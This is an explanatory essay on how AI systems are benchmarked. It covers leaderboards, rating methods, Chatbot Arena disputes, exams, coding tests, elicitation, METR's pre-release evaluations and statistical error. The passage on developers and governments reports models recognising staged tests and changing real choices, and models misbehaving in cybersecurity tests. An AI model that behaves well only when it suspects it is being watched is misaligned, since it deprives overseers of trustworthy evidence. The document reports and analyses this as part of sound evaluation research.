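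A trustworthy ranking helps someone choose a method to train on their own data, but the top method may still not be good enough to use. The handwritten digits show that a ranking can also mislead if the benchmark is much easier than the problems people will face later.

### From GLUE to MMLU

In 2018 a group led from New York University released GLUE, which combined nine tests of English, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into one average score. Like earlier common tasks, it had training sets, hidden test answers and a public leaderboard. But teams could first train their models on any other text, and models trained this way soon dominated the leaderboard. In 2019 systems passed the human baseline, which was the score people got on the same tests. That year much of the same group released SuperGLUE, which had eight harder tasks, and systems passed its human baseline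 by early 2021.

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. It has no large training set of its own, so a model has to rely on what it has already learned, with at most a few worked examples in the prompt. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, got 44% right, when guessing would give 25%. MMLU suited models that could attempt almost any task, but it dropped the common-task method's practice of giving every competitor the same training data.

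### When models train on different data

Hardt thinks the old stability of rankings depended on this shared training data. When every team trains on the same images, a higher score is a sign of a better method. Language models, however, train on huge collections of web text whose contents outsiders neither know nor control. One model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another, including, in the extreme case, the test questions themselves. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. The single skill level in the simple model above is no longer enough to describe a system, because its preparation for the particular test matters too.

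His remedy is to train every model a little further on the same examples of the task before testing and comparing them. This restores part of the common-task method without training a model from scratch. The comparison helps a researcher who wants to know which model is the better learner, but a customer who will use a model as it comes may not care why it does well on their task. The extra training also requires access that companies don't always give to outsiders.

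Hardt argues that benchmarks combining many tasks pose another threat to rankings. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the benchmark orders models by their average rank. A comes first, with ranks of 1, 1 and 2 against B's 2, 2 and 1. Now add two weaker models that trail both on the first two tasks but fall between B and A on the third. A's rank on the third task drops from 2 to 4, and B takes first place overall, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt draws on the theory of voting, where the same problem arises, to argue that no way of combining rankings avoids every such flaw. The ranking becomes more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied.

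## What do contests and head-to-head rankings show?

The benchmarks that researchers shared from the 1980s onwards needed problems with known answers. A game between two systems doesn't need an answer key, because the rules determine the winner. A contest also stays difficult as systems improve, since the opponents improve too. But each result only describes a pair of players, so rating each player individually requires combining many results.

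### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

Chess players do this with ratings. In the system designed by the physicist Arpad Elo, every player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected result. If A has the rating Ra and B has the rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and A's expected score is 1/1.56, or 0.64. In a game without draws, A should win about 64% of the time. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76% and a lead of 400 to 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change them, and a rating of 1500 can't be interpreted without the other ratings on the list.

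After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between the player's actual and expected scores. If K is 20, a player who beats someone rated 100 points higher gains 20 × (1 − 0.36), or about 13 points, and the loser drops by the same amount.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952. They gave each player a positive strength, s, and set the probability that A beats B at s_A / (s_A + s_B). If a player with rating R has strength 10^(R/400), this is Elo's formula. Elo's method updates ratings after each game, so recent games count for more, which suits people whose play changes. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model instead uses all the results at once to find the strengths that make them most probable, which suits a computer program that stays the same throughout.

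Both methods rate every player on a single scale, so if A is rated above B and B above C, A must be rated above C. Real results may not fit such an order. Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. If every pair plays 100 games, each player wins 100 out of 200 and all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict an even match between any two of them, although one player in each pair wins 75% of the games.

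The schedule matters too. Suppose A and B play 300 games while the other pairs still play 100.

| | Rating with 100 games per pair | Rating with 300 games between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1551 |
| B | 1500 | 1449 |
| C | 1500 | 1500 |

The players are the same as before, but A has met its easiest opponent more often. A now has a higher rating than C, even though C beats A three times out of four.

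### Chess, Go and robot football

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The match proved that a machine could beat the champion under tournament conditions, but six games are weak evidence of which player was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Today's best chess programs are rated hundreds of points above any person, and nobody doubts that they are stronger. But they earn those ratings almost entirely against other programs, so the exact size of their lead over people is uncertain.

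In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Later Go programs became stronger still, and one of them, KataGo, is part of a real cycle. KataGo plays better than any human professional, but in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to exploit its mistakes. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet it played so badly that amateurs could beat it. KataGo's excellent results against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness.

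RoboCup, a robot football tournament, began in 1997 with the aim of beating the human World Cup winners by 2050. Its matches test vision, movement and teamwork together, which few benchmarks do. However, winning shows at most that a team was better than that year's other entrants. Hernández-Orallo remarks that the champions of some AI competitions seem to owe their titles mostly to luck, as in many sports, and that organisers don't use statistical tests to check whether the winner was really better.

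His main worry about contests is that the results depend on the opponents. This makes it hard to compare two competitions with different entrants, or to tell whether this year's winner is better than last year's. Organisers could keep old entrants in the competition and rate everyone on one scale, but designers might then specialise in beating old, weak programs. A fixed standard opponent has the same drawback, because if everyone had to play the draughts program Chinook, people would build programs to play against it.

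Hernández-Orallo would rather generate new opponents automatically. Random players are usually very bad, so he suggests giving the generated ones extra information or computing resources to make them competitive. The choice of opponents can greatly affect the results. In one experiment he describes, researchers tried 2,000 simple programs in games with 50 different teams, then used the best eight programs as the competition. The average result fell, but the results spread out more, which suggests that strong opponents make it easier to tell good programs from bad ones.

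The General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, is meant to prevent programs from specialising in one game. The programs receive the rules in a formal language only when play starts, and they must play without human help. The games range from noughts and crosses to chess, and some have hidden information or simultaneous moves. The organisers also add new games, so it is hard to prepare for a particular one.

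This competition comes much closer to testing an ability than a chess match does, but its range is still limited. Hernández-Orallo points out that many good players in it would be helpless at Atari video games, and vice versa. He suggests, among other things, withholding the rules so that programs have to learn them by playing.

### Votes between two anonymous chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, runs matches between chatbots by having people compare their answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors bring new prompts every day, so a model can't simply memorise a fixed set of answers.

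*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site first used Elo's method and then switched to the Bradley–Terry model. Counting wins would be unfair, because a model that met weak opponents would look better than it was. Under the site's policy (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the ranking. New and leading models may appear more often than others, so the operators reweight the votes to keep this from biasing the scores. In the example above, reweighting would make the three ratings equal again, but they still wouldn't show the cycle.

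Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which is the range of ranks the model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the models' scores. The spread matters because the top models' scores are close. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that in early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, give or take 5, from 27,189 votes. The runner-up had 1505, give or take 4.

By late November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. With a 24-point lead, the top model should win only about 53% of its matches against the seventh. Claude Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that joined the ranking in February. They may tie because both answer everyday questions well enough that voters rarely notice a difference. IT之家 adds that the scores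 reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

### Length, layout and other influences on voters

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The model then estimates how much each feature affects the votes, separately from the chatbot's strength.

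Suppose a wordy chatbot wins 60% of its matches against a concise one, but only half when their answers are equally long and similarly laid out. Its lead would be about 70 points before the correction and roughly zero after it. The correction is sensible, but it can also take away credit when an answer is longer because it contains more of what the user needed. And it can't remove the influence of features nobody has measured, such as flattery.

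The operators have found other biases since then. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in one new type of vote, which interrupts an ordinary chat to offer two answers, people favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The operators added terms for both effects in May 2026.

### The Llama 4 entry and private testing

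In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, not the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. They released more than 2,000 of the matches for inspection and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, compared with second for the experimental one.

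Later that month, Singh and colleagues made a broader charge. They examined data on two million matches and 243 models, and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of their models and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they disclose this.

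As with reused test sets, the best of several scores is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

Singh and colleagues argued that large companies also had an advantage in access to data. By their estimate, OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

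In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024. The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was only noise. The related benchmark used 500 fixed prompts and a model as the grader, with no human votes. The operators also rejected the paper's simulation, in which private testing raised scores by up to 100 points, because its authors had chosen the amount of variation. The paper's figures for that simulation are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

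The operators are right that the scores of the identical copies were statistically indistinguishable, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish will choose the highest. On average, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high if the margin of error is 20 points either way, and about 5 points too high if the margin is 5.

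The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That is far below 100 points, but in November 2026 it would have lifted a model from seventh place to third. Private testing probably can't make a weak model look strong, but it can change the order among close competitors, at least around the launch, when companies most want publicity.

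Companies also test versions that differ, and the winner may then be the one voters actually prefer. The operators see this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The Llama 4 case shows the limit of that argument, because a version tuned to please Arena's voters wasn't the model Meta gave its users.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy adopts neither proposal, so companies may still test several versions and withdraw them. But the score of a privately tested model now counts as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. If a company releases a different model from the one it tested early on the site, Arena takes the model off the ranking until it has been tested again.

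### How people use the ranking in late 2026

The ranking has become a large business. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and ten million monthly users. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026 and came from a paid evaluation service. The customers include AI developers, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026), so Arena earns money from companies it ranks. That is a good reason to want the votes and methods open to outside checks, though it doesn't show that the rankings are biased. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data.

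Since June 2026, Arena has gone beyond votes on single answers and also ranked agents by what happens in real working sessions, including how often users have to correct them. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, describes a November change that ties the agent scores to a fixed set of established models. A model's score no longer drops just because the average competitor has improved. The change resembles Hernández-Orallo's proposal to keep old entrants in a competition, and it makes scores from different months easier to compare.

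### AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad

AI systems also take part in contests designed for people. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for people under 20, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers.

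A year later, the Chinese company RedNote announced a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also announced one. *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline. RedNote said that human help was forbidden and that the organisers graded its answers. Outside the official process, an investor gave the problems to four other AI systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported full marks for all of them. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got everything right.

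These results are good evidence that the systems can write complete proofs for hard problems they haven't seen before, since the organisers choose new problems every year. They are less informative about the size of the improvement, because 35 and 42 points differ by a single problem and six problems are a small sample.

A gold medal is also a relative result, because the organisers set the cut-off so that roughly the top tenth of that year's contestants receive one. It compares a machine with talented teenagers working alone for nine hours over two days, while a company may run many attempts in parallel on many computers. A medal doesn't show that a system can do mathematical research, where people have to choose their own questions and don't know whether a solution exists. Several systems got full marks in 2026, so their Olympiad scores can't show which is the best mathematician.

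## How are the strongest models tested today?

Developers rely mostly on tests they can run at any time, because strong models come out too often to wait for a yearly event like the Mathematical Olympiad. Anthropic alone released at least four between June and November 2026. To run a test, evaluators choose the items, write the prompt, build the scaffold, set a computing budget, run the model one or more times, grade the results and report a score. The choices they make at each step can change the score, whether the model is answering an exam question or repairing software.

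### An exam question

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard academic questions, made by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. They wanted a harder test because models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older test of 57 subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper.

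Nearly 1,000 experts from about 50 countries wrote the questions. Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and most of the others have a short written answer. One published sample asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) screened each question for *Humanity's Last Exam* by giving it to several of the best models of the time. A question with a written answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed, and experts then reviewed them in two rounds. The final set has 2,500 questions, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as too specialised to answer with a quick web search.

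The standard prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning, give a final answer and state how confident it is. In the simplest set-up, the model has no scaffold and can use only what it learned in training. In a run "with tools", the scaffold lets it search the web and run code, so the testers have to block websites that might contain the answers. The budget limits how much text the model may produce while working. A second model then compares the final answer with the correct one, so that "2" and "two pairs" both count. The testers report the percentage of right answers.

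The best score on the full set in early 2025 was 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The improvement is very large, but the scores aren't strictly comparable. The early models had no tools. The questions were also chosen because models of that generation got them wrong, so 8% understates how many expert questions those models could answer in general.

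The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. That result can't be compared directly with Fable's 74.2%, because the model and the questions are both different.

### A software repair

A team led by Princeton University researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. Its items come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A human programmer had already fixed each bug and added tests to check the fix. The team started from about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept 2,294. They required at least one test to fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, which showed that the test detected the bug.

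One item comes from Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Its users can combine simple mathematical models into larger ones, and one of its functions computes which outputs depend on which inputs. A user noticed that this function gave wrong answers when one combined model was nested inside another, and a programmer fixed the error by changing a single line.

The model gets the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair, but not the new tests. The scaffold gives it a command line and a way to edit files. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. It might search for the function, reproduce the error, edit the code and run the project's existing tests. This continues until the model submits its work or uses up its budget.

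The grader then applies the model's changes to a clean copy of the project and runs two groups of tests. The first group, which has two tests in the Astropy item, failed until the human repair and must now pass. The second group passed before the repair and must still pass. The model gets 1 point if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

This method can accept a working repair even if it looks nothing like the programmer's. But a bad repair can pass if it breaks something the tests don't check, and a good one can fail if the tests require a detail missing from the bug report. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's makers had programmers check the items and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. This was the usual version until flawed tests and leaked answers made its top scores hard to interpret.

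Testers also have to decide what to do with repeated attempts. If a model has probability p of solving an item on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The higher number is relevant to an attacker, who can see when a break-in has worked, but less relevant to a programmer who gets ten different repairs and can't tell which is right.

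### How elicitation changes the score

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported a score of 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per item. It also reported 80.2% for a set-up in which the model made several attempts, the testers discarded repairs that broke existing tests, and another model chose the best of the rest without using the hidden tests. Tools make a similar difference to exam scores. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with them.

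The computing budget can matter even more. The UK government's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Testers measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In results the institute published in March 2026, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A low score on this test may therefore only show that the testers stopped early.

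Larger budgets also make it harder to follow progress over time. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of later results from the same network, doesn't fit a trend line to one of its measures because most of the older models had fewer attempts or tokens. Some models also cost much less per token than others, so a buyer might prefer to compare what each model achieves for the same money rather than the same number of tokens.

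One way to compare models is to give them all the same scaffold. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine models, testing them on 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific assistant run by the researchers' company, K-Dense. Each model got the same tools, and the researchers wrote no model-specific prompts and didn't retry failed runs. They acknowledge that using a single scaffold isn't neutral, because the scaffold can affect an agent's score about as much as the model does.

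They had also started with 200 requests, but kept only those that every model ran to completion, partly because several models refuse some requests on safety grounds. All nine averages therefore cover the same requests, but they provide little evidence about requests that at least one model refused.

The requests had no answer key, so three other models acted as judges. They read the transcripts, opened the files each run produced, and gave marks out of 10, where 8 meant work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first. Zero, one or two models reached 8, depending on the judge. The judges broadly agreed on the order of the nine models, and Brueckner and colleagues sensibly treat that order as a firmer result than the marks.

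### The main kinds of test

The table gives one example of each main kind of test, with a published score from 2026.

| Kind | Example | What the system does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Mathematics | International Mathematical Olympiad | Writes proofs for six new problems | 42 of 42 points (RedNote's system) |
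| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in real software | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Computer use | OSWorld-Verified | Operates ordinary desktop programs | 79.6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Science | K-Bench | Carries out scientists' requests | 8.04 of 10 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Security | The UK institute's simulated network | Attacks a company's computers | 28 of 32 steps, best of ten attempts (Claude Opus 4.6) |

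The coding, computer-use and security scores are for models from the first four months of 2026, and newer models may well do better. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, but a human baseline can help interpret a single row. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, so a score near 80% suggests the model does at least as well as they did on this kind of short, well-defined office task.

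Public security tests have become too easy for the strongest systems. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said the firm's agents beat every public security benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater sells the services of such agents, so his claim calls for some caution. But to find out how dangerous a new model is, testers now need harder tests of their own, such as the UK institute's network.

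### Developers and governments

Developers do most of the testing and publish many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers biological threats, hacking and attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, among other subjects. It also summarizes outside testing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card in detail.

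A developer can test a model before anyone else has it and choose which safeguards to switch on. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for approved organisations. A test of Fable shows what the public can get it to do, which may be much less than the underlying model can do.

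Developers also have a commercial interest in the results, though their cards do include unfavorable findings. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Another problem is that models sometimes recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers used a system with access to Mythos 5.2's internal activity to examine transcripts of staged situations. They found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card contains little information about how this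 changed the model's behaviour. This gap is serious because good conduct in a staged situation is weak evidence about real use if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test.

Governments test models too. The UK institute publishes many of its results, while US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the strongest models. Officials can use sensitive information about weapons or computer networks in classified tests, but the public can't check the results.

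### What METR gets to see before a release

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. In much of its recent work, it studies how far models can automate AI research, since this could make AI progress much faster. Its reports on Anthropic's models describe what an outside evaluator gets to see.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR had hoped to find an upper limit to the model's abilities but had too few hard tasks to do so. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

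METR got more information for the next models. For Mythos 5.1, it received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. It also had ten business days to test the model and could read the model's reasoning, which helps an evaluator see why a run failed. But METR based its conclusions mainly on Anthropic's information and its own knowledge of earlier models, and used its own tests as supporting evidence.

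METR again had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR said it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had followed its own safety rules, so its report doesn't certify that the model is safe.

METR did this work under an unpaid agreement, which removes one obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early version of the model, which limits what readers can conclude from them.

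### METR's investigation of Anthropic's research

A few days earlier, METR had published a much deeper investigation. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which no outsider can learn by testing a finished model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, and it interviewed researchers. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

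Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into a single number. The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's rough estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

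In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the computers to run it, and the experiment may produce nothing useful.

The exact rate matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met it, based on what it expected from future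 models and not on what it had observed from current ones.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to say where important evidence was missing and to publish its main conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the removed material included the analysis of what might slow progress down. That analysis would be especially useful for forecasting the next year.

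### The case for outside testing, and its limits

Anthropic's August risk report shows why an outside reader is useful. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the public could not have learned from the published version.

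An outside evaluator can also find faults in an argument without running new tests. In May, METR reviewed the corresponding section of an earlier risk report and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Part of the problem was a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions weren't detailed enough.

But METR could do all this only because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and a developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could offer less access next time. METR can still publish a conclusion that the company dislikes, as it did in May and November, but METR itself said that readers then have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers get the evidence without the company's permission.

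## How large are the errors in a benchmark score?

Some of the error in a score is random. The test may happen to include items that suit the model, and the model may answer the same item differently on another run. A longer test reduces this error, and a formula gives its likely size. Error also comes from faults in the test, such as mistakes in the answer key. If one answer in twenty in the key is wrong, adding more items of the same quality doesn't reduce the resulting error, so someone has to look for the mistakes.

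### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard statistical methods to language model tests. The method treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The evaluator wants to know how the model would do on the whole pool, and the score on the sample is an estimate of that. When each item counts as right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

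SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score as a proportion and n is the number of items. For a score of 80% on 200 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many items.

Published margins are often narrower than this because they show only one standard error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 38% ± 3% on 290 very hard mathematics problems and 19% ± 6% on the 48 hardest. The 95% interval for the second score runs from about 8% to 30%.

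The formula covers only the error that comes from drawing test items at random. Benchmark makers rarely choose items that way, and a different way of choosing them can affect scores far more than chance does, as it did when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same 200 items. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.8² + 2.6²), or 3.8 points. The second model's lead would be only about one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

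But the scores aren't independent, since both models answered the same questions. Suppose their results were as follows.

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 156 | 4 |
| First model wrong | 12 | 28 |

Both models answered 156 items correctly and 28 incorrectly, and those items don't help show which model is better. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error of those differences. Here the difference is +1 on 12 items, −1 on 4 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.0784, so the standard error is √(0.0784/200), or about 2.0 points. The same lead of 4 points is now about two standard errors, just enough to pass the usual test of significance.

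Because the models differ on only 16 items, that formula slightly understates the uncertainty. In an exact calculation, two equally good models would split 16 items at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so the result favours the rival but is not conclusive.

Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, under assumptions he considers reasonable. Many benchmarks are much smaller. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that it didn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that even this 30-point gap isn't statistically significant.

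### Related items and repeated runs

The simple formula also assumes that the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for the correlation between results on the same passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about what 1,000 independent questions would give. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error.

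Running a test several times reduces the part of the error that comes from a model's varying answers. With K runs, the squared standard error is

SE² = (V + W/K)/n

where V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between items, and W is the average variation between runs on the same item. In Miller's example, those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. Two runs then cut the squared error by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

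This supports Hernández-Orallo's complaint about researchers who run 20 problems ten times each. Under Miller's assumptions, the standard error of that design would be about 7 points, compared with 3.5 for running 200 problems once. Repetition makes more sense when no more items are available. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In Miller's example for a test of that size, running each model ten times instead of once would reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

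Testers might instead lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but Miller advises against it. At zero temperature, a model that would otherwise get a true/false item right 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would get it right 40% of the time always gets it wrong. The answers stop varying, but the score may no longer describe the model as people use it. For example, if the model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly from 33% to 100%, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

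### Prompts and settings

Epoch AI found that popular programs for running GPQA Diamond use different prompts and temperatures. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Chance may account for part of that range, since a single run has a standard error of about 3 points. The usual margin of error doesn't include the effect of the prompt, because every question in a run uses the same prompt. Evaluators can measure that effect only by trying several prompts.

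Differences in set-up don't always distort a result. Google reported a score of 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the two scores are consistent. But readers can't assume that other reported scores would match independent tests. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complained that developers produced their MMLU scores inconsistently. They retested many models with one standard set of prompts and published every prompt and answer.

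The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each question eight times with the options reordered. Two versions of a model named Jev chose the same option every time on only 58% to 59% of the questions, and more than a third of those consistent answers were wrong. The language models in the comparison did better, but about a fifth of their consistent answers were also wrong.

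### Epoch's audit of FrontierMath

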